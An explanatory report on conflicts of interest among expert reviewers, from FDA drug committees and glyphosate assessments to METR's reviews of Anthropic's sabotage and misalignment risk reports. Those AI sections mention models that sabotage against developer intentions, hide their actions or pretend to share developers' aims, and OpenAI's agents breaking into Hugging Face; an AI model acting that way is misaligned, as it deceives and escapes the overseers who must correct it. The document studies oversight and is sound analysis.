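None of these bodies lets governments vote on the experts' text. While governments were still negotiating the UN panel's design, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* that the UN should let governments vote, but without the climate panel's line-by-line vetoes.

The plan assigns the scientific work and the political approval to separate bodies. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the annual report. No member could be a current employee of industry or government, or earn significant money from either. Four working groups would supply the material, and each could include up to three people with ties to industry or campaigning organisations. An elected council of 40 member states would approve the experts and the final text.

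A government that disliked a passage could add a footnote saying so, but changing the wording would need the support of two-thirds of the council. This is a clever answer to the climate panel's main weakness, because an awkward passage would stay in, with the objection beside it.

Rewriting the scientists' text would take two-thirds of the council's 40 votes, or 27. Developing countries make up 134 of the UN's 193 members, so they would hold about 28 seats on a proportional council, enough to rewrite the text if they all voted together. They seldom all agree, and Morse and colleagues would reserve some seats by region and make sure that leading AI countries took part, which would change the numbers. But the final report would also need two-thirds approval, so any 14 governments could hold it up.

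The UN instead chose a panel of 40 individual experts, with no political approval of what they write. According to Oweke, developing countries had wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel, but richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for political influence. The lack of political approval protects the text, but governments that never agreed to the findings may find them easier to ignore. A council probably would not have won over the United States, which objected to the UN doing this work at all.

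### When the same people sit on several panels

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report both warn about loss of control. The two groups are not very independent of each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-leads the UN panel. At least four other members of the UN panel contributed to the first Safety Report: Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Schölkopf. So did Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat. The UN panel's report cites the 2026 Safety Report at least seven times, sometimes for important claims, such as that the public's assurance of safety rests largely on developers' goodwill. When the UN panel repeats a claim on the authority of the Safety Report, the minister gets no new evidence for it.

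If two panels are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, the average of their estimates is as good as the average from 2/(1 + r) independent panels. Two panels with uncorrelated errors therefore count as two, but with a correlation of 0.8 they count as about 1.1, so the second adds very little. Nobody has measured the correlation between these two bodies' errors, and neither body gives the estimates needed to measure it.

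The five shared members can't dictate the report of a 40-member UN panel, most of whom had no part in the first Safety Report. Replacing them might not help much, since both groups review the same published research. If companies withhold a worrying result, both will miss it, and if a popular experiment is misleading, both may repeat it. Shared members make this worse mainly when they decide which studies matter or how to word a disputed conclusion, as a chair often does.

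Overlap also helps, because people who worked on one report can save the next group months of reading. This mattered for the UN panel, which had only a few months to produce its first report. Morse and colleagues recommended making Britain's AI Security Institute vice-chair of the UN's working group on risk to keep the two efforts aligned. That would avoid wasted work, but it would make the working group less useful as a source of a second opinion.

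The EU panel has the best chance of providing one, because the Commission can obtain evidence that the other two never see. The UN could also ask a few scientists who worked on neither report to review its next report, due before the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, and publish their comments alongside it. It would help to include people who think the risk of losing control is negligible, and to ask everyone involved for a probability.

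## Evidence on capture: drug committees, a weedkiller and pollution auditors

The committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new medicines are the best place to study whether money affects expert judgment. Most members are academic doctors and scientists, and many have consulted for drug companies or own shares in them. They vote on the record, often on a yes-or-no question about a single drug. Researchers can therefore compare the votes of members with and without financial ties, which they cannot yet do for an AI panel.

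### Do financial ties change votes?

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined the transcripts of 221 FDA drug committee meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At least one voting participant declared a financial conflict at 73% of the meetings, but the FDA rarely excluded anyone over a conflict. The study came from Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened in 2001 to sue the FDA for disclosing too little about members' financial interests.

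To see whether the ties mattered, the researchers took one question about a specific drug from each of 76 meetings, then compared members at the same meeting, leaving out unanimous votes. Members with a tie to any affected company were 1.10 times as likely as their colleagues to vote for the drug (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). Oddly, the ratio was 1.20 for members tied to a competitor and 0.74 for members tied to the drug's own maker. The 0.74 figure is too imprecise to be much use, because it rests on 11 meetings and its interval runs from 0.39 to 1.39.

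The FDA objected that voting for a rival's drug goes against a member's own interest. Lurie and colleagues had suggested that any tie might reflect a friendly attitude to the industry, which would explain the pattern without anyone voting for personal gain. The FDA then paid for a larger study. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) extended the data to early 2008 and found no evidence that members favoured the companies they had ties to.

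*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed a much bigger sample, 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years, and found a clearer result. Members whose only financial ties were to the drug's maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting in the maker's favour that members with no ties had. For members tied to both the maker and its competitors, the odds were 1.16 times as high, a difference that could easily be chance. For members who sat on an advisory board for the maker alone, they were 4.97 times as high.

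Odds ratios can make effects sound larger than they are. The New York Times' *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) gives the same results as probabilities: 52% for members overall, 63% for those tied only to the maker, and 84% for those on its advisory board alone.

This evidence doesn't prove that the money changed anyone's mind. Companies tend to invite doctors who already like their drug onto their boards, and those doctors would have voted for it anyway. For someone staffing a committee, the cause matters less than it seems, because the vote tilts towards the company either way.

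A committee member's relationship with a company may matter more than how much money the member could gain. Golec and Vernon (2009), in *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?*, found that committee meetings in 2006 had little effect on the share prices of the companies involved, so members with a few thousand dollars in shares had little to gain from a vote. The sample was small and the FDA supported the work, but the result fits Pham-Kanter's finding that members who sat on a company's advisory board leaned most strongly toward that company. Advisory board members work with the company's staff and may hope to be asked back.

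### Would removing conflicted members change the outcome?

Excluding the conflicted members would not have turned a favourable majority into an unfavourable one, or the reverse, at any of the 76 meetings. It would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight. Most of that difference may be due to arithmetic rather than bias, because when a committee votes 12 to 1 in favour, removing almost any member shrinks the margin.

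Individual votes can tilt without changing the outcome. If each of a committee's 13 members independently has a 52% chance of voting yes, the drug wins a majority about 56% of the time. If one member has ties that raise their chance to 63%, the drug's chance rises by only about 2.5 percentage points, because a single vote matters only when the other 12 split evenly. In practice the effect would usually be smaller, since committees are often close to unanimous. But if six of the 13 members had such ties, the drug's chance of winning would rise to about 70%.

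Ties to drug makers probably did matter in one well-known case. In 2005 the FDA asked a panel about three painkillers suspected of causing heart attacks. Members who had consulted for the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members' votes, the panel would have recommended withdrawing two of the three. The meeting fell outside the period that Lurie and colleagues studied, and the FDA did not class it as a product meeting. It attracted attention because the result was so striking, so it is evidence that ties can change a panel's recommendation, but not of how often they do.

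Later research has not settled the size of the effect. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and found mixed evidence on members' votes. The evidence was far more consistent for members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Those with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. This is unsurprising, because companies sometimes pay for supporters to travel to the meetings.

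### The cost in expertise

A strict ban on financial ties may remove the people who know most. Companies and regulators want advice from the same specialists, which researchers call the "shared pool dilemma". Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta (2007), in *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*, scored 124 committee members on their experience, publications and citations. The 32 who had needed a waiver, which is permission to take part despite a conflict, averaged 0.40, and the others averaged 0.31. Holding everything else equal, closing that gap would take about 14 more years of experience or 260 more publications. (The score measures general eminence, not knowledge of the particular drug.)

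In the same study, researchers looked for replacements for 17 members who had waivers. In 88 hours of searching, they found 70 people with an average score of 0.54, 30 of whom had stated in print that they had no conflicts. The study, which the FDA had commissioned, concluded that a conflict-free committee was "speculative". Six public interest groups looked at the same numbers and told the FDA that it could easily find experts without conflicts, according to FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007).

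Printed statements aren't fully reliable, since three of the 17 members known to have conflicts had declared none in their papers. If conflicted candidates did so at the same rate, about 21 of the 70 were actually free of conflicts. That is enough to fill 17 seats, but not to cover every speciality, and nobody asked whether any of them would serve. So suitable people probably existed, as the groups said, but finding them would take more work, as the FDA's contractor said.

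In 2007 Congress limited the number of waivers. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that members' average expertise then fell sharply, and that votes for approval rose, the opposite of what reformers had expected. This is the best evidence that strict rules have drawbacks. But the drugs under review also changed over time, and more votes for approval do not necessarily mean worse decisions.

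An earlier report by the same researchers, Golec and Cooper's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2015), compared committee members' votes with the FDA's eventual decisions. For drugs the FDA approved, conflicted members were about 40% less likely than other members to have disagreed with the decision. Golec and Cooper suggest that conflicted members may be better judges. Agreement with the FDA is a weak test of judgment, though, because the FDA takes the committee's advice into account and can itself be wrong. A Pfizer lawyer sat on the board of the institute that published the report.

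The committees have kept working with few waivers. Congress removed the limit in 2012, but GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), an audit for Congress, reports that waivers stayed below 4% of participants every year from 2015 to 2024. This shows that the FDA could fill the seats, but not that the advice was as good as before.

Rules about money also don't prevent an official who wants a particular answer from appointing committee members who already believe it and have no financial conflicts. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a Public Citizen publication, complains that Martin Makary, as FDA commissioner, convened "expert panels" whose members the agency's leaders handpicked, outside the committee rules.

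### Glyphosate: opposite verdicts in one year

Glyphosate is the most widely used weedkiller in the world. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) called it probably carcinogenic to humans. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides for the EU, found it unlikely to cause cancer.

The usual explanation is that the two bodies answered different questions. A hazard is something that can cause harm at some dose, and a risk is the chance that it will do so at the doses people encounter. Lincoln Daily News published this explanation at the time and quoted a toxicologist who said the two opinions weren't directly comparable.

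The distinction between hazard and risk doesn't explain the disagreement very well. Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues point out in *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (2017) that the EU process also begins by identifying hazards, and that its definitions of "limited" and "sufficient" evidence are similar to IARC's. The two bodies disagreed at that first step, before anyone considered doses in food. Most of these researchers worked for EFSA, so they had good reason to use the hazard-and-risk defence if it was sound.

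EFSA (2015) itself said that a different distinction "mainly explains the differences": it had assessed pure glyphosate, while IARC had also considered the products farmers spray, which contain other chemicals. This could explain some of the disagreement about whether glyphosate damages DNA, because some products damaged DNA in tests and pure glyphosate did not. It can't explain the disagreement about tumours in animals, because both bodies rejected the published animal cancer studies of sprayed products as inadequate and relied mainly on company studies of pure glyphosate.

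IARC and the EU assessors did not have all the same company studies. IARC accepts company studies only if it can find them in public documents, so it used six as summarised in old reports by regulators. The EU assessors had the original reports and five further studies that they considered valid. Extra studies with no clear effect make an isolated positive result look more like chance, so the rules on admissible evidence probably explain a fair part of the disagreement.

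But the two sides also read shared evidence in different, defensible ways. In a 1993 study of mice, four of the 50 males on the highest dose developed a cancer of the blood vessels, and none of the other 150 males did. If four tumours occurred at random among the 200 mice, the chance of all four being in the top-dose group would be about 0.4%. IARC gave weight to this kind of trend across doses. In a comparison with only the 50 untreated mice, the chance is about 6%, just above the conventional 5% cut-off. A sceptic can add that researchers who test for many kinds of tumour in many studies will find some striking results by luck.

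The human evidence was also open to interpretation. IARC and EFSA reviewed the same studies of people exposed to glyphosate, some of which found more cases of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. IARC called this evidence "limited", while EFSA reported that the EU's experts considered it "very limited" and therefore too weak to support a classification.

Nobody can measure how much of the split came from who sat on each panel, because nobody swapped the members or gave both panels the same file, but there is indirect evidence. The Irish Examiner's *Variance in expert views on whether the herbicide glyphosate is carcinogenic* reports that all but one of the EU member states' experts agreed that neither the human nor the animal evidence showed that glyphosate causes cancer. IARC's 17 experts had settled on the opposite classification. Two panels drawn at random from one pool and given the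 same instructions and evidence would be unlikely to divide this way. Selection could have caused the split, but so could different evidence rules or members deferring to one another.

Tarazona and colleagues compared 53 pesticides that both IARC and the EU had assessed. About half had equivalent classifications, and among the rest the EU was stricter slightly more often than IARC. However, most of the pesticides on which IARC was stricter came from its recent assessments, so this pattern may have changed.

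### Charges of bias on both sides

Critics of the EU assessment focused on its dependence on industry. GMWatch, a campaign site, objected that outside scientists could not see the extra studies EFSA relied on. Germany's risk assessment institute had prepared the first draft. A 2019 analysis commissioned by members of the European Parliament found that about half of the draft's chapters on published health studies had been copied from the companies' application. The institute denied any wrongdoing. *If glyphosate was deemed "probably carcinogenic," why did regulators still approve its use?* repeats a charge that nearly half of EFSA's experts had conflicts of interest. That figure covers the agency's panels in general, so it is weak evidence about the people who judged glyphosate.

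IARC's critics pointed to Christopher Portier, a statistician who advised its panel without a vote and later led an open letter attacking EFSA's conclusion. Soon after IARC announced its classification, he agreed to work for law firms that later sued Monsanto, glyphosate's original maker. He denied that the money had influenced him. The money came after the classification, so it could not have paid for it, but a panel member can anticipate future work.

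Reuters reported in 2017 that the panel's chair, Aaron Blair, had known of unpublished data from a large study of American farmers that showed no link with the lymphoma. He testified that the data would have made the classification less likely. IARC's rule against unpublished work had kept the data out. The rule protects a panel from secret company studies, but here it excluded publicly funded evidence that favoured the company.

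There is still no agreed answer on whether glyphosate causes cancer, so the panels cannot be scored for accuracy. In June 2025 the European Commission asked EFSA and the EU's chemicals agency to evaluate new animal data on glyphosate and cancer.

### Gujarat: changing who hires and pays the auditor

Neither the drug votes nor the glyphosate dispute can show cleanly that payment causes bias, because nobody assigned the financial ties at random. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat came much closer to showing this. State rules required many polluting factories to have a yearly audit by a private firm. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client.

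Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers changed several things together, as 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development projects, describes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of taking measurements.
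- Independent agencies repeated a random sample of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the new incentives changed what they reported.

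Pollution itself fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, roughly enough to move a factory from the 50th percentile of pollution to the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the greatest risk of penalties once the regulator had accurate figures.

This is the strongest evidence of the three cases because factories were randomly assigned to the new system. Its main limitation is that the changes were introduced together. Central payment might have had little effect without the repeat measurements, or the repeat measurements might have produced nearly all of the effect.

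### Applying the evidence to AI

The Gujarat reforms would suit the parts of AI review that involve routine measurement. One team could measure how often a set of attacks gets past a model's safeguards, and another could repeat a random sample of the tests. A public body could assign the teams and pay them from a levy on developers, so that no team would lose its next contract over a harsh report. This would be a large change for reviewers hired by AI companies, who depend on the developer for access as well as work.

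The random assignment is harder to copy. A lottery among three qualified groups gives little protection if all of them hope to work with the same developer later. Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of human extinction by repeating a measurement. The closest substitute is to have a second team check the individual steps of the argument.

Pham-Kanter's results suggest that an adviser with ties to several AI companies may be a safer choice than one who depends on a single company. This should hold when the question is whether one firm's model is more dangerous than its rivals'. The results are much less reassuring when the question is whether frontier AI as a whole could cause a catastrophe, because every developer would gain from the same answer. Drug committees seldom face such a question, so their votes are weak evidence of how advisers would answer one.

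Few specialists understand both frontier models and a particular harm, whereas the FDA's contractor could search medical schools across the country for experts. If six of the 13 people on an AI panel had exclusive ties to the developer, a bias no larger than the one in the drug votes could decide close cases. Excluding all six might leave nobody who knows how the company trains its models.

The FDA's old waiver system let some conflicted members join the discussion but not vote. An AI panel could treat the developer's current employees and paid advisers the same way, and question them in public. Former employees are a harder case. Those who have sold their shares have no direct financial stake, though they may keep their old colleagues' assumptions or hold a grudge. A former employee who still owns shares in a private AI company may have far more at stake than the typical FDA adviser, whose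 conflicts in the 2007 study had a median value of $14,500.

The rules on evidence need as much care as the choice of members. The UN's AI panel works largely from what companies publish, while the EU's panel can ask the Commission to demand internal documents. The two could reach opposite verdicts on the same model, much as IARC and EFSA did on glyphosate, and each side's supporters would blame the other's experts. Before publishing, each panel could list the evidence that only it has seen and say whether that evidence changed its conclusion. Where confidentiality allows, a few members of each panel could also assess the other's file, which would show how much of the disagreement came from the documents and how much from the experts.

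## Reviewers engaged by the company: METR and Anthropic

The nonprofit evaluator METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access to anything they haven't released. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's claims about catastrophic risk in five rounds. Anthropic controlled access to the internal evidence. METR agreed every time that the risk was low, though its reasons changed a good deal.

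| Review | Anthropic's claim | Internal evidence METR saw | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, test data, staff interviews | Agreed, and found the reasoning mostly sound |
| March 2026 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to questions | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
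| May 2026 | Very low risk from Opus 4.6 automating research | Private supplement, internal review, survey questions | Agreed, but found the evidence in the report inadequate |
| October 2026 | Low risk from misaligned models | Internal risk report only | Agreed, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| November 2026 | Low risk from automated research | Private risk report and extensive other data | Agreed, but thought the models might have crossed a warning threshold |

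### The pilot review

Anthropic started the reviews voluntarily. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the first one as practice for duties that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous models, might later impose. "Sabotage" here means actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR had earlier prototyped the idea of matching safeguards to measured capabilities, and many developers then built their policies on it, so METR had some intellectual stake in showing that such policies could work.

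According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, a draft critique by an internal team, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not reached one of the company's danger thresholds. METR then questioned key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic also invited METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR found them small and justified, since they mostly concerned training methods that would help competitors.

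METR fully agreed with one of Anthropic's three main supporting claims, that Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks. It mostly agreed with the other two, that the model could not reliably hide what it was doing and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor problems. The published version listed three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response.

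The exchange of drafts improved the report, but it meant that METR was reviewing an argument it had helped to fix. METR also had to take many of Anthropic's statements on trust, and it conceded that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Its verdict was loosely worded, calling the risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body of the review without defining either term.

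### Accepting the conclusion without the argument

To avoid judging its own fixes, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's next sabotage report in March 2026, one of the version it first received in February and one of a revised version. It told readers to rely on the first review. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic left out of the public report, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions (METR, 2026).

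METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It added that its confidence came partly from the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but a company can't have such evidence before a release, when it most needs to know whether its model is safe.

The May review was much more critical. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of how people inside the company used the model, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could add to the danger by speeding research up considerably before automating it fully.

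METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. An auditor who finds that a company's records don't support its profit figure will not sign the accounts, even if the figure looks about right. METR gave its opinion on both the evidence and the conclusion, which is more informative than a signature. But anyone who hears only that METR agreed with Anthropic will miss its more important finding, that the report's evidence was weak.

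In August Anthropic published a much longer report covering February to July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (those pursuing goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of that assessment, so the company had also asked its own model to judge it.

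METR published its opinion of the misalignment section on 20 October. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and little to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

A safety case that depends on limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve. METR had already relied on this argument in May, and by November it was less secure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

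The five agreements are therefore evidence that, up to mid-2026, Anthropic's models couldn't do enough damage for safety failures to become catastrophic. They are weaker evidence that Anthropic keeps its models safe, and don't count as five independent confirmations of that. METR gave no probabilities with its verdicts, so nobody will be able to use them to measure its calibration.

### A veto that went unused, and redactions that didn't

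The October review had the most restrictive terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of their text. Anthropic did neither, and its comments led to minor wording changes and an improvement in method but did not alter the conclusions.

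Anthropic approved an unflattering review, so its veto probably did little harm here. A veto is still a problem because outsiders see only the reviews the company approves. A reviewer may also soften a draft before the company reads it, and a promise that no conclusion changed during the company's checks doesn't rule that out.

In November Anthropic gave METR far more evidence, but readers saw little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR had the right to disclose that evidence was missing and to say whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

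Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a safety concern if faster AI progress is dangerous, but a company would also want to withhold such information for commercial reasons, so readers can't tell from the explanation which motive mattered more. The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. A different reviewer could have looked at the same file and disagreed, and readers have no way to check.

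METR had not run into this problem on the same scale in its earlier projects. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from the exceptions marked in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had warned about relying on private evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because an auditor needs an agreed standard and a claim that can turn out false, and research on losing control of AI has few such standards or claims. If that is right, giving one trusted group deeper access won't be enough, because other scientists need to see the evidence to develop the standards.

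### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to employees', and called on other companies to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the first team was from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace.

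*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms of METR's review. METR's team can use internal tools roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, and the company encourages its staff to speak to them as colleagues. METR will publish its assessments, and Anthropic gave up the right to block them. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the contents.

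These categories sound much narrower than the right METR described three weeks later, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information from the November publications. The two documents may describe different agreements. But Anthropic removed a lot in November, and anyone assessing the new arrangement should look at how much it actually removes.

Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in frontier models, including an understanding of how tests can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. It says they must also be independent, so they can't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Both criteria are sensible, but Anthropic decides which evaluators meet them.

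The company is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological threats, and with the consultancy Accenture. It was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face, the AI platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in July. A wider mix of evaluators would help most if at least two of them examined the same evidence, because if each takes a separate subject, there will still be only one outside opinion on each.

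### Friends, tokens and funders

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, citing mostly facts that METR itself had disclosed. METR had written that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

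*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) adds two examples. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That answers the charge that he was an OpenAI director during the investigation, but not the broader worry that the field is small and people move between the companies and their evaluators.

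The usual defence is that the field is small and few other people understand the models. This is fair, and the FDA faced the same trade-off with its drug committees. Judging by those committees' votes, it helps that METR has worked with several rival developers. But financial records don't show friendships, and nobody has measured how much friendships affect judgments about AI.

METR is funded by donations, has a small contract with the European AI Office, and refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept large quantities of free "tokens", the units in which companies sell the use of their models, which it says it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges objects that these tokens have a cash value, probably millions of dollars. The stronger objection is that METR needs them to do its work, which looks like the operational dependence that Anthropic's own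 criteria exclude. A rule requiring every developer to supply approved evaluators with tokens would largely remove the problem, because no company could then withhold them after a harsh review.

Gyges also traces METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving financed the research centre from which METR split off. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic, is married to the company's president and co-wrote the sabotage report that METR reviewed in 2025. More recently, METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but concedes that there is no proof.

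Curi reports that some critics make the opposite complaint, singling out people at METR for their close ties to effective altruism. Sympathy for Anthropic would lower METR's risk estimates and alarm about AI would raise them, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

METR's published criticism is good evidence that it doesn't just say what Anthropic wants. It is weaker evidence that the verdicts are unbiased, since METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion all five times, though an honest reviewer would have done the same if the risk was low. The best test would be to give the same private file to reviewers with no such ties and compare their answers. In its conflict-of-interest policy, METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest. Readers can then discount a verdict, but they can't tell from the disclosure how much to discount it.

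Gyges also objects that METR has too little power and too few staff. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't remove them, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access at any time. METR could embarrass Anthropic by publicising its removal, but it couldn't make the company change a safeguard or delay a model. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, and embedding a team of six at each of six companies would take 36 people.

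### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Anthropic describes one commitment as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

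Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditors, so the party under review chooses its judge. The timetable makes this worse because minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors should be in place. A company could use that month to hire a firm that it expects to interpret the standards leniently.

The approach fits what the administration wanted before the Accord. Curi reported in September that the White House preferred the industry to find ways to police itself, and quoted an official who said the companies had the most expertise. Some officials and executives also thought the existing safety groups were too close to the leading developers. This concern could steer companies towards large contractors such as Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for clients. Such firms may have fewer personal ties to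 the developers, but they have a clear commercial incentive to win further contracts.

Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review one another's models. Rivals would have the expertise and motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them. Developers are also unlikely to show competitors the kind of information that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

### Verifiers with a licence

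Several governments are considering a compromise in which the state licenses private verifiers and developers choose among them. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes the main versions. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to retain licensed organisations that audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court. A failed Californian bill would have gone further by shielding certified developers from lawsuits.

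A licence can keep out incompetent firms, and a duty to report to the government makes it harder to hide a bad result. But Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects that developers would still usually select and pay the verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling securities shopped around for the agency that would give them a good credit rating, and the agencies competed by being lenient. The state could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but it would need experts who could check the verifier's technical judgments, and a government with such experts would have less reason to outsource the work.

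Shopping around for a verifier can do damage even if every verifier is honest. Suppose three verifiers each have a 20% chance of mistakenly passing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. If the developer must accept the one it is assigned, the chance of a mistaken pass is 20%. If it can try each in turn until one passes the model, the chance is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Requiring every verdict to go to the regulator, including those from verifiers the developer then drops, would expose most of this shopping.

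The companies are also trying to influence the legislation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked bill that Anthropic drafted as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Lawmakers need technical advice, but a developer that helps write such a law may shape the rules for its own reviewers.

### Letting a regulator choose

If a regulator assigned and paid the verifiers, as in the Gujarat experiment, they would have no client to please. Assigning verifiers by lottery and ordering repeat tests also takes less expertise than judging a frontier model, so Weil's objection to licensing has less force here.

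The main weakness is that a government can be biased too, a worry the June order against Anthropic had already raised. An official who could pick the reviewers might choose people sure to condemn a disliked company or clear a favoured one. A lottery reduces that danger, provided someone other than the official decides who goes into the draw.

A draw for AI reviewers would have very few candidates. METR's six embedded staff already make up about a sixth of the organisation, and an evaluator assigned to a new company every year would lose much of what it had learned about the last one. To address this, a regulator could leave each team in place for several years and have a different team repeat its most important tests. It would also have to guarantee access by law, since a company's staff are likely to give less help to a reviewer the company didn't choose.

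### Insurers who pay for their mistakes

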